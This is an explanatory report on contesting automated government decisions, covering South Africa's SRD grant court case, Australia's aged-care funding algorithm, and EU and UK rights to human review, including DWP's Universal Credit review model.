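| Online applications only | They are quick and reduce fraud | Invalid; people may also apply at SASSA offices |
| Counting any deposit as income | Leaving out loans and gifts could add up to R60 billion a year | Income means regular money from work, business or investments |
| Database checks | They show who receives money from other public bodies | Invalid; keeping the records accurate is the government's job |
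| Bank check | No other method is as reliable | Invalid; it cannot tell what a deposit is for |
| No new evidence on appeal | None; the government conceded the point | Invalid; the word "not" comes out of "may not submit" |
| Payments stop if the budget runs out | This has never happened | Invalid; the threat to people's rights remains |
| Not paying some approved applicants | Technical faults and outdated bank details | Unlawful; SASSA must produce a plan |
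| Grant of R370 and income limit of R624 | The country cannot afford more | Invalid; the minister must plan increases |

The campaigners lost on one point, their objection to the application form's questions about gifts and other money. Twala found the questions reasonable, as long as SASSA did not treat every answer as income.

His definition of income would deal with the funeral case, because money collected once to pay an undertaker is not regular pay. The ruling on unpaid grants also matters to successful appellants, because winning an appeal did not guarantee payment. Both sides agreed that 10% to 15% of approved applicants did not get their money in a given month.

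The government used its concession about evidence to defend the rest of the system, including the bank check. Its lawyers argued that the court didn't need to strike down the check because a wider appeal could correct mistaken exclusions. Twala thought the correction would come too late, since people who need the grant for food would have to wait for the appeal. There are about a million appeals a month, so he had good reason to doubt that a better appeal could make up for a check that is wrong so often.

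Twala went further than he had to and struck down the bank and database checks altogether. The campaigners had offered a fallback, under which SASSA would report within six months on how it was fixing the bank check and ignore the check's results until the court was satisfied. Twala accepted that a scheme of this size needs protection against fraud, but his order does not specify what should replace the checks.

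### Why fewer people received the grant

According to the judgment, SASSA approved 10.9 million of about 15.8 million applications in March 2022 and 5.6 million of about 8.1 million in April. *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a Wits University explainer by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes a fall from 16 million recipients to 5.6 million to the new digital process, but the judgment's figures do not support such a simple explanation.

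New rules that April made online applications compulsory, made the bank check decisive, and cut the income limit from R595 to R350. SASSA had previously applied the R595 limit only on appeal. The rules covered only applications made from 1 April, so some people may not have reapplied yet.

About 69% of applications were approved in each month, so almost all of the fall came from fewer people applying. Those who did not apply could have had no internet access, known they were over the new limit or not yet reapplied. The vetting may still have refused more eligible people than before, because a different mix of people probably applied in April.

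In August 2022, after another charity, Black Sash, went to court, the government raised the limit to R624. By March 2023, SASSA was approving 8.3 million of 14 million applications. The online-only rule and the bank check were still in place, so the higher limit and the extra time to apply probably explain much of the recovery. But the approval rate had dropped to 59%. Stricter vetting or more applications from people over the limit could explain the drop.

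The budget affected people less directly. After approvals had already fallen, it fell from R44 billion to R36 billion for 2023–24, and then to R33.6 billion, enough for about 8 million people. The Treasury told the court that the money had never run out and that nobody had lost a grant because of a shortage of funds. In *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (Daily Maverick, 2026), Kelle Howson of the Institute for Economic Justice argues that the Treasury set the budget first and that officials then added barriers to keep the number of recipients within it.

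Twala agreed that the barriers were meant to save money, which the Treasury denies. He inferred this largely from the barriers' effects and the government's failure to justify them. An eligible person who is wrongly refused loses R370 whatever the motive, but the motive matters because officials who need to keep the number of recipients down have little reason to make appeals work.

### Section 71 and the Supreme Court of Appeal

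Twala based his ruling on the constitution. Section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act, South Africa's data protection law, offers another possible argument. It resembles the European rule on solely automated decisions, and prohibits decisions that have legal or other substantial effects on a person and rest solely on automated processing intended to profile them.

The act makes an exception for decisions governed by a law or code of conduct that specifies appropriate measures to protect people's interests. For decisions about contracts, the act requires these measures to include a chance to make representations and enough information about the underlying logic to do so. The government could argue that the SRD regulations are a law of this kind, or that checking a month's deposits does not amount to profiling. The government would find it harder to show that an appeal without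 new evidence protects people's interests.

The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to advise the court, relied on section 71 in its submission to the Supreme Court of Appeal. Its lawyers read the section as guaranteeing human intervention and a clear explanation.

The appeal court heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury's lawyer, Gilbert Marcus, argued that decisions about social spending belong to the government, and said the wider changes the campaigners wanted would cost between R93 billion and R109 billion a year. Van Eeden warned that payments would stop if the court changed the vetting, because the department would have to redesign the whole programme. Brickhill answered that the order did not set the size of any increase, and that the government could take affordability into account.

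The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons reported on the delay. The government has extended the grant until March 2028. It has also drafted a permanent income support policy to replace the grant, but the Treasury insisted on waiting for the judgment before the policy proceeds.

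## Australia's aged care assessment tool and the limits of review

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home, such as cleaning, meals or physiotherapy, must first be assessed. A trained assessor visits or phones them and enters their answers in a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool. Since 1 November 2025, when the Support at Home programme began, software has used those answers to set each person's funding, and the assessor cannot change the result. Anyone who disagrees can ask for a review, but its value depends on whether the reviewer can change the result itself or only correct the answers it was based on.

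### From an interview to a funding level

Support at Home has eight levels, worth from 10,731 to 78,106 dollars a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Someone placed one level too low loses between about 5,300 and 20,000 dollars a year. The process works like this:

1. The assessor interviews the person and fills in the tool, using whichever of its 11 standard clinical tests are relevant. These cover matters such as mobility, memory and depression.
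2. An algorithm applies fixed rules to the answers and produces a funding level.
3. Another algorithm puts the person in a priority category, which affects how long they wait for the money.
4. The assessor writes a support plan that fits the level.
5. An assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, signs off the level and the priority.

Assessors can also type notes about the person, but the algorithm does not use them. Julia Atkinson, an official at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, told a Senate inquiry that the notes help the assessor write the support plan. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that Senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if they did not affect the level of care or the priority.

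The delegate who signs the decision has an equally limited role, because the software determines the outcome. Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 requires delegates to set the level by the method in the government's rules, according to internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Atkinson told the senators that the human decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers described the person accurately.

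The department's assessment manual allows staff to override the tool in a few situations. They can recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a permanent place in a care home for someone who will not also receive ongoing support at home. They cannot move a person from level 3 to level 4. The government removed that power in its 2024–25 budget, but the department was still phoning assessment organisations to explain the limits just before the launch. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had previously been told they could use their clinical judgement. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final version a betrayal of what the group had intended.

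### How worse health can lead to less help

In *Senate Speech*, in March 2026, Scarr described a person with motor neurone disease, a progressive illness that weakens the muscles. The person had asked for more support, but the tool assigned less. In the online petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, someone whose partner has a brain tumour reports that a reassessment moved the partner from level 3 of the old system's four levels to level 3 of the new system's eight, which pays for far less.

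Part of the explanation is that the government moved people from the old Home Care Packages to Support at Home without reassessing them, so their support still reflected an earlier assessor's judgement. Anyone who later asked for more help had to be assessed with the new tool. Its algorithm scored their present condition, and the result could be a lower level of support than they already had, even if their health had declined.

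A simplified, invented scoring rule shows how. Suppose the tool gives 0 to 10 points each for difficulty with walking, washing and memory, and sets the level by the total: 5 to 9 points is level 2, 10 to 14 is level 3, and 15 to 19 is level 4. Under the old system, a woman had 4 points' worth of difficulty with walking, 4 with washing and none with memory. That would have put her on level 2, but her assessor knew that she often choked on food and needed someone with her at meals, and approved support equivalent to level 4. A year later she is weaker, and the new tool scores her

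6 + 6 + 0 = 12.

This puts her on level 3. Her difficulties have increased by half, but her support has fallen because her choking is now recorded only in the assessor's notes.

A lower level isn't always a mistake, since the earlier assessor may have set the previous level too high. Somebody has to compare the lower level with the person's needs, including those the algorithm leaves out, to find out whether it is right.

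### Correcting the answers or changing the result

Suppose the woman asks for a review, and the reviewer finds that the assessor should have given her 9 points for walking instead of 6. Her total becomes 15 and she moves to level 4. But if all the scores were right, she can get more support only if the reviewer has the power to depart from the formula.

An internal reviewer probably has no power to set a different level, because the Act requires the level to follow from the prescribed method. Scarr pointed out that the department's guide for assessors forbids overriding, but the relevant rule, 81-10, does not mention it. That omission is unlikely to let a reviewer change the level, since a delegate needs a legal power to do so, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman has since concluded that the current law gives assessors none.

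A review that corrects an assessment's answers is still useful. Greg Pugh, another department official, told the Senate inquiry that assessors carried out about 24% of assessments by phone, when they could not watch the person stand up or cross a room. According to the Hindustan Times article, each of the 11 clinical tests also has its own error rate, and the errors compound. If every test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 11 right would be only 57% (0.95^11). This overstates the danger, because very few people take all 11 tests and a small mistake may not change the level, but it shows why someone should check the answers.

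According to the same article, people often cannot do this themselves because they do not know the specific reasoning behind their scores. The woman in the example might see that level 3 was too low for her but not know whether to dispute her walking score or the way the tool treats choking.

Pugh told the inquiry that the department had registered around 800 requests for internal review since November. It had finished 181 of them and changed the decision in 24, or about 13%. By June 2026 the number of requests had passed 1,000, according to AAP's *Minister backs aged-care automation likened to robodebt*.

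The department did not tell the inquiry the total number of assessments these requests came from. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, they would have done about 80,000 in the five months to the end of March, by which time the minister was already citing 800 requests. On this rough estimate, only about 1% of people assessed would have asked for a review.

The 13% does not measure how many levels were wrong. If reviewers can correct only the answers, a person whose answers are accurate but whose level is unsuitable loses the review, and the tool's result is counted as correct. South Africa's grant appeals have the same problem when the tribunal repeats the original bank check.

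The government's first changes also dealt with the assessment answers. In June 2026 the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool. Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported that assessment errors could now be corrected, but that the review would not consider giving people power over the result.

### The government's case for the tool

The government's main argument is equal treatment. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said that a human always carries out the clinical assessment. He said the automated part applies the rules, which have to be the same for everyone.

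Pugh gave the Senate inquiry evidence that the old system treated people unequally. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20% to 25% of packages at the highest of the four levels, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%. Some places may have had older or sicker applicants, but a gap that large probably also reflects differences between assessors. If every assessor could override the new tool freely, many of those differences could return.

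The argument about money is weaker. Pugh linked over-generous assessments to the 4 billion dollars that went unspent under the old system, which AAP describes as "wrongly allocated". But people can also leave money unspent because they cannot find anyone to provide the care. When an MP later complained that the government had underspent by 1.4 billion dollars in the last financial year, Rae blamed a lack of provider capacity, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

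Consistency also doesn't show that the levels are right. The best test would be to assess many people, record the care they then received, and see whether it kept them well. The Hindustan Times article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts used each person's assessment answers to estimate how much support that person would need. Experts can disagree, and the article raises the concern that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than they would.

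The department collected a good deal of data, including 22,002 assessments in a trial that began in April 2023. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. The consultants mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding assessments, and did not examine whether it could replace the human decision-maker. They thought it prudent to run the system for a period before it affected anyone's funding. They also found that fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, had taken each of the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria. This leaves less evidence about how much support people with these problems need.

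### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026 and published a 104-page report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had not adequately explained how answers produced results. Anderson wrote that without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box".

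It published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result. If they could, an adviser could run a client's answers through the rules and see whether the problem was in an answer or in the formula.

Anderson also found that the department had not followed the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendation on review routes and plain explanations, or its call for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In June, health officials had told senators that nobody outside the department had audited the tool's results, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*.

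In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and the 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it had used to adjust the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. For instance, the human override was available in a small 2022 trial, so that trial could not show what would happen without the override.

The report is strong evidence about how the department ran the system, but not about how often the tool is wrong, because Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. He did receive complaints. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports one from a family whose mother has a progressive neurological illness and was told to expect a wait of 10 to 11 months. Anderson also criticised the department for not making enough use of complaints to detect faults.

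### Who should be able to change a result

Anderson recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The Senate had already voted for something similar. On 2 July 2026 it passed a bill co-sponsored by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Aged Care Insite lists its three main changes:

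- Assessors would get back their discretion over the result.
- Decision notices would have to be more transparent.
- Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could have a backdated reassessment.

The last of these would help people who accepted a low level because they did not know they could question it, though they would still have to come forward.

The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, and the petition accuses the government of blocking it there. According to HeadTopics, the Senate committee examining Support at Home also used an interim report to call for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms.

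The government prefers to deal with exceptions centrally. In July it announced that assessors would be able to refer results they considered wrong to the department, and it expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. Central decisions allow the same officials to apply the same standard across the country, but the process could easily become a bottleneck. If assessors referred 5% of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would have 10,000 cases to decide. It had finished 181 internal reviews when Pugh gave his figures. Anderson doubted that the referral process would be enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*.

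If assessors could change the level during the assessment, people would avoid that wait. To limit inconsistency, the department could require written reasons for each change and compare how often different assessors make changes. Frequent changes for the same condition would suggest a fault in the formula. The government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, which is due to report in the first half of 2027.

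The same question is arising in disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians, is moving towards using software to generate each person's budget after a needs assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. In September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would cover automated decisions across the federal government. It would require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome and would give humans the power to override it, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

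## The right to contest in European and British data protection law

People in the European Union and Britain have a general right to ask a human to review certain automated decisions. The right comes from data protection law, so it covers banks and employers as well as public bodies. But it applies only when software decides more or less alone, and public bodies often keep a member of staff somewhere in the process.

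### Article 22 and its threshold

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. *Article 22*, on the law firm Fieldfisher's site, reproduces the British version, which used the same words. The right does not apply if the organisation needs the decision for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

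Public bodies mostly rely on a law that authorises the decision. Article 22 requires that law to protect the people affected but leaves the details to each country. In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 required the public body to tell the person in writing that the decision was solely automated, and the person then had a month to ask for a reconsideration. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22 itself requires organisations to offer human intervention, meaning that a person reviews the decision if the affected individual asks. Organisations must also let the individual give their point of view and contest the decision.

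To use Article 22, a person has to show that the decision was fully automated and that its effect was serious enough. The table shows how this test might apply to some of the systems described earlier, as if the GDPR also covered Michigan's and Australia's.

| System | Did software decide alone? | Was the effect serious enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | Yes | Yes; people owed repayments and penalties |
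| HMRC's Child Benefit suspensions | Arguable; staff decided, but without checking payroll records | Yes; payments stopped |
| Australia's aged care funding levels | Arguable; a delegate signs but cannot change the level | Yes; the level sets the funding |
| The ICO's automatic email replies | Yes | Probably not, if staff still read the email |

Whether software decided alone is often the harder question, because an organisation can involve a person without giving them much to do. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill Debate* includes a speech about three UK-based drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software detected apparent fraud. Uber argued that staff had been involved. The court found that the staff's part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", and the drivers won.

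### When a score counts as the decision

One organisation can also calculate a score that another acts on. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in *SCHUFA Holding* in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it unfavourable information about her. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. SCHUFA's view was that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision.

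The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan almost every time. The Court of Justice was also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The woman would have had to ask the lender to explain the refusal, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

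The same problem can arise between public bodies. In the Child Benefit exercise, the Home Office matched the travel records and HMRC suspended the payments. If HMRC's staff suspended payments to nearly everyone the match flagged, a court that followed *SCHUFA* could treat the match as the decision. This is not certain, because the ruling was about contracts. British courts also do not have to follow EU rulings made since Brexit, though they may take account of them. The EU court did not say how heavily someone must rely on a score before they "draw strongly" on it. A lender who follows the score 99% of the time clearly does, but whether 70% is enough is arguable.

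### What explanation a person can demand

The GDPR's right of access, in Article 15, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. The Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Austria's authorities and courts agreed that she was owed an explanation but disagreed about whether she had received one.

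The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. An acceptable explanation could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a credit agency might tell the woman that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one. She could then check whether the agency had the right move-in date.

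Dun & Bradstreet also argued that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, as Idaho did when people asked for the formula that set their care budgets. The court ruled that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that a country may not decide the matter in advance, as Austrian law did by generally denying access that would endanger a trade secret.

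### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a right to an explanation that applies even when software did not make the decision alone. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation if an organisation used a high-risk AI system's output to make a decision about them. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits and whether to reduce, stop or reclaim them.

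Article 86 therefore covers decisions in which a member of staff followed an AI system's recommendation, which often fall outside Article 22. But it gives people only a right to an explanation, so they still need a review or appeal under other laws to have the decision changed. It also covers only AI, and the Act's definition is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging and Michigan's logic trees, which caused some of the worst errors in any of these cases, would probably not have counted as AI.

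Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used for benefits, until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would keep the date for Article 86 but postpone the section that defines which systems are high-risk. Until that section applies, a public body could argue that none of its systems are "high-risk", so it has no duty to explain them under Article 86.

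### How Britain replaced Article 22

Britain, by contrast, has relaxed its restrictions on solely automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. The old rules still govern decisions made before then, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO as describing a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

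Article 22A keeps the old threshold but defines it more precisely. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their health or finances. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect.

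If a decision meets both conditions, Article 22C requires the organisation to have four safeguards. It must

- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations, which means putting their side of the case;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest the decision.

Organisations no longer need one of the three old exceptions before making a solely automated decision, but Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These decisions need either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. This protects people claiming disability benefits more than people whose claims depend only on their income.

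For benefits, the change may be smaller than it looks, since British law already authorised automated decisions. The legal magazine Counsel points out that section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make them, on the assumption that a human is responsible for the computer. By March 2025, DWP had 38 automated processes in use and had retired another 20. Together they had handled 44.46 million claims, although most of the processes may well have done routine work without deciding anything.

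Article 22D gives ministers considerable control over the scope of the right. With Parliament's approval, they can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect, and that add to the safeguards. They could use this power to extend the right to systems that fall just short of the threshold, or to exclude systems that a court might have decided were covered.

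### What the ICO expects of a review

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles, including a chapter on safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). The consultation closed on 29 May. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due in the summer, but in late November the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described ICO guidance on the subject as forthcoming. A code of practice will follow, probably in 2027, and courts will have to take it into account.

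Under the draft, organisations must tell people more than most of the notices in the earlier cases did. The organisation must explain what the system decided about the person, how it reached that decision and what the decision means for them. A general description of the system in a privacy notice is not enough. The explanation should specify which factors contributed, whether the system profiled the person and whether data from another organisation affected the result. The ICO's example is a loan applicant, who might need to know which data the lender used, what period it covered and which risks the system identified.

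The organisation must also tell people how to use their rights, and should do so when it gives them the decision. The ICO argues that a vague notice leads people to challenge decisions they would have accepted if they had understood them.

The ICO distinguishes human intervention from human involvement, which is a person's part in making the decision, before it takes effect. A decision with meaningful human involvement is outside Article 22C altogether. If there was none, the person can ask for human intervention, and the reviewer should have

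- all the data and original facts that the system used;
- any new evidence the person sends, which the reviewer has to consider;
- training in what the system can do and how it goes wrong, including bias;
- the authority and discretion to change the decision.

South Africa's grant tribunal would fail this test because its rules bar new evidence. Australia's aged care reviewers would probably fail it too if they can correct the answers in an assessment but cannot change the resulting level. The outcome in Britain is less clear if benefit law fixes a result by formula. Data protection law gives a person the right to a reviewer, but it probably does not allow the reviewer to pay people whom the benefit rules exclude.

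Spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the organisation, not the affected person, chooses which cases to check. If a public body checks 5% of its automatic refusals at random, it may discover a fault in the system, but someone wrongly refused still has a 95% chance that nobody will look at their case. The ICO wants organisations to study the results of the reviews people request, since the system may need repair if reviews often change its decisions.

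Organisations must act on a challenge without undue delay and within a month. They can take another two months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but they must explain the extension within the first month. Three months is a long wait for someone who has lost the money they live on, and none of the four safeguards requires a public body to keep paying in the meantime. On this point they offer less protection than *Goldberg v. Kelly* gave American welfare recipients in 1970.

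The reviewer also works for the organisation that made the decision. Someone who is still dissatisfied can complain to the ICO or go to court, but the ICO deals with the use of personal data and cannot award a benefit. The person has to appeal under benefit law to get one.

People who look up their rights may get an outdated answer. The ICO's page for the public, *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement*, still describes the old prohibition and its three exceptions, under a note that the new Act is in force. Its practical advice is still sound. People can ask for a review by phone or in writing, and should confirm a spoken request in writing so that they can prove they made it.

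### A model notice

The table contains a short notice based on the draft guidance. In this example, software has refused an application for an invented benefit, the Winter Heating Grant, without any human involvement.

| What the notice says | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| We have refused your application for the Winter Heating Grant. You will not receive the £300 payment. | The ICO requires the result and its actual impact. |
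| A computer system made this decision. No member of staff looked at your application. | People cannot use the safeguards if they do not know that the decision was automated. |
| To qualify, your average pay from August to October must be £1,400 a month or less. We calculated yours as £1,520. | This gives the rule and the factor that decided the case. |
| We used figures your employer sent to HMRC: £1,400 for August, £1,400 for September and £1,760 for October. | The person can compare these with her payslips, and knows who supplied them if they are wrong. |
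| If your October pay had been £1,400 or less, we would have approved your application. | This follows *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and points to the figure most worth checking. |
| If you disagree or think we have missed something, call, write to or visit us by 9 December 2026. You can send payslips or other evidence. | This covers representations and the right to contest. A real notice would add the phone number and addresses. |
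| A trained member of staff will look at your application and anything you send. They can change the decision. We will reply within one month of hearing from you. | This offers human intervention and states what the reviewer can do. |
| You can ask for a written statement of reasons. If you still disagree after our review, you can appeal to an independent tribunal. | These rights come from benefit law, not data protection law. |

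The deadline in the notice is invented. The ICO's draft does not set a deadline for the person, but benefit law often does, and she could lose her appeal if she misses it. The notice's wording also matters because Article 12 of the UK GDPR, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Rights of the data subject*, requires messages about these rights to be concise and easy to understand, in "clear and plain language".

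Suppose that in October the woman who receives this notice was paid £360 that her employer had owed her since the spring. She can see from the notice which month to query, and she can send the payslip. If she had been told only that she did not meet the income condition, she would have had to guess what to query. Her challenge may still fail, because the grant's rules may count back pay in the month it arrives, but she would then know that she was disputing the rule rather than the figures.

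### Software that picks claims for review

A system that DWP was testing in November 2026 shows how much depends on the threshold. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. In 2022 DWP set up the Targeted Case Review to check existing Universal Credit claims for mistakes and fraud. In the trial, a machine learning model that looks for patterns in past cases helps choose which claims to review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, DWP says its staff will always decide what happens to the reviewed claims.

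People whom DWP selects for review have 14 days to prove that they are entitled to the benefit, sometimes with documents that are years old, or risk losing it. This description comes from the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group cited in Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. The Lab puts the number of reviews at over a million a year and found that only 21% uncover a payment error. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* reports a similar 20% for 2024–25, when DWP had expected 24%. At a million reviews a year, the Lab's figure would mean that about 790,000 people had to prove their entitlement even though their payments were correct.

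Whether Article 22C covers them depends on the decision in question. The decision to change or stop someone's benefit is clearly significant, but a member of staff makes it. A *SCHUFA* argument would be weak, provided that staff treat the cases the model selects as they treat other reviews. Staff find no payment error in about four cases out of five, so being selected does not determine the result.

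The other possibility is to treat the selection itself as a decision. If nobody looks at the model's choice before DWP contacts the claimant, software alone has made that decision. It is harder to show that the effect is similarly significant, because DWP could fairly argue that a request for documents leaves the person's benefit unchanged and that people chosen at random would face the same demands. But software may repeatedly select the same kinds of people, and a claimant who can't find the documents within 14 days can lose the benefit.

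The selection of a claim for review probably falls outside Article 22C, at least for people who can produce the documents in time. They can challenge a decision to cut their benefit, but not the selection of their claim. Ministers could change this under Article 22D by declaring that such a selection has a significant effect. DWP could then either offer the four safeguards or have staff check each selection before it contacts anyone. If the model made a million selections a year and staff spent ten minutes on each, the checks would take about 167,000 hours. That is the work of roughly 100 full-time staff, compared with the up to 3,000 that DWP plans to add to its counter-fraud teams.

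Staff who have no time to think about a case may not be meaningfully involved in deciding it. In a letter threatening legal action over suspended Universal Credit payments, Public Law Project (2024) argued that DWP had suspended so many payments in recent years that its caseworkers could not have been meaningfully involved. The number of suspensions alone doesn't prove this, since a large department has many caseworkers. The time caseworkers spent on each case and the share of the software's flags that they rejected would be better evidence.

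DWP's own wording adds to the confusion. In response to a freedom of information request, the department released heavily redacted data protection assessments for the review scheme. In one, the relevant part was entirely blacked out, and in another the only words left were *‘There will always be a human intervention’*, according to a post of that title on rightsnet, a welfare rights forum. In the ICO's terms, DWP was promising human involvement, which removes the right to human intervention.

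### Secrecy and the researchers' objections

DWP says it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. This is reasonable, because a fraudster who knew the exact criteria could evade detection. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that DWP also withheld information from 17 fields of the public record for an older model, which scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. DWP cited the exemption for preventing crime.

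There is also a good argument for using a model. The National Audit Office puts the savings from reviews at an estimated £581 million over three years. A better way of choosing which claims to review could also spare honest people an unnecessary review. If 20% of reviews find an error, DWP reviews four correct claims for every incorrect one it finds. At 40%, it would review only one and a half.

Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab object that DWP's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and people from abroad. DWP's assessment of the advances model supports part of this. The model was more likely to flag people aged 35 and over, although the flags on their requests were less likely to be right. It was also more likely to flag non-UK nationals, but staff rejected their flagged requests as often as those of UK nationals. That could mean the flags were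 equally accurate for both groups, or that they influenced the staff. DWP acknowledged that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it.

Nobody can check for bias on many other characteristics. Amnesty International told MPs that the design of DWP's data systems prevents testing of the advances model for bias by race or gender, which may make the system "untestable for discrimination". When the MP Ben Spencer asked in October 2026 how many claims AI had referred for investigation, with results by protected characteristic, DWP gave no figures. The minister replied that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). This answer does not mention the trial, but is consistent with it because a case review is not a fraud investigation.

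The researchers also object that claimants often do not understand why DWP has chosen them. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, is based on interviews with 22 people who had been through a review. It concludes that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process, but 22 interviews are too few to show how common the problems are. The Lab wants DWP to explain its reasons better, ask for fewer documents and review nobody more than once a year.

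DWP could do all of this without publishing the model's criteria. It could tell claimants that software helped choose their claim for review and which part staff want to check, such as housing costs or savings. French law already requires decision notices to mention the use of an algorithm, even when staff made the final decision. Under the sensible compromise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the organisation shows the criteria to a regulator or court, which decides how much should stay secret. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments currently judge for themselves what to leave out of the public register. People can complain about a refused freedom of information request, but they have no equivalent route for a gap in the register.

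The 2025 Act takes another approach to secrecy in its rules for the police and other bodies that deal with crime. They may withhold the four safeguards if telling the person would, for example, hinder an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A similar rule for benefit reviews would at least ensure that a person had checked the model's selection.

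### What DWP removed from its privacy policy

In August 2023 DWP rewrote the section on automated decisions in its privacy policy, the personal information charter. PublicTechnology's *DHSC amends personal data policy to reflect ‘automated decision making’* compared the old and new versions. In the new version, DWP acknowledged that it used automated processing in some decisions and might make some entirely by software where the law allowed. It no longer mentioned "meaningful input from staff" or "review or appeal options".

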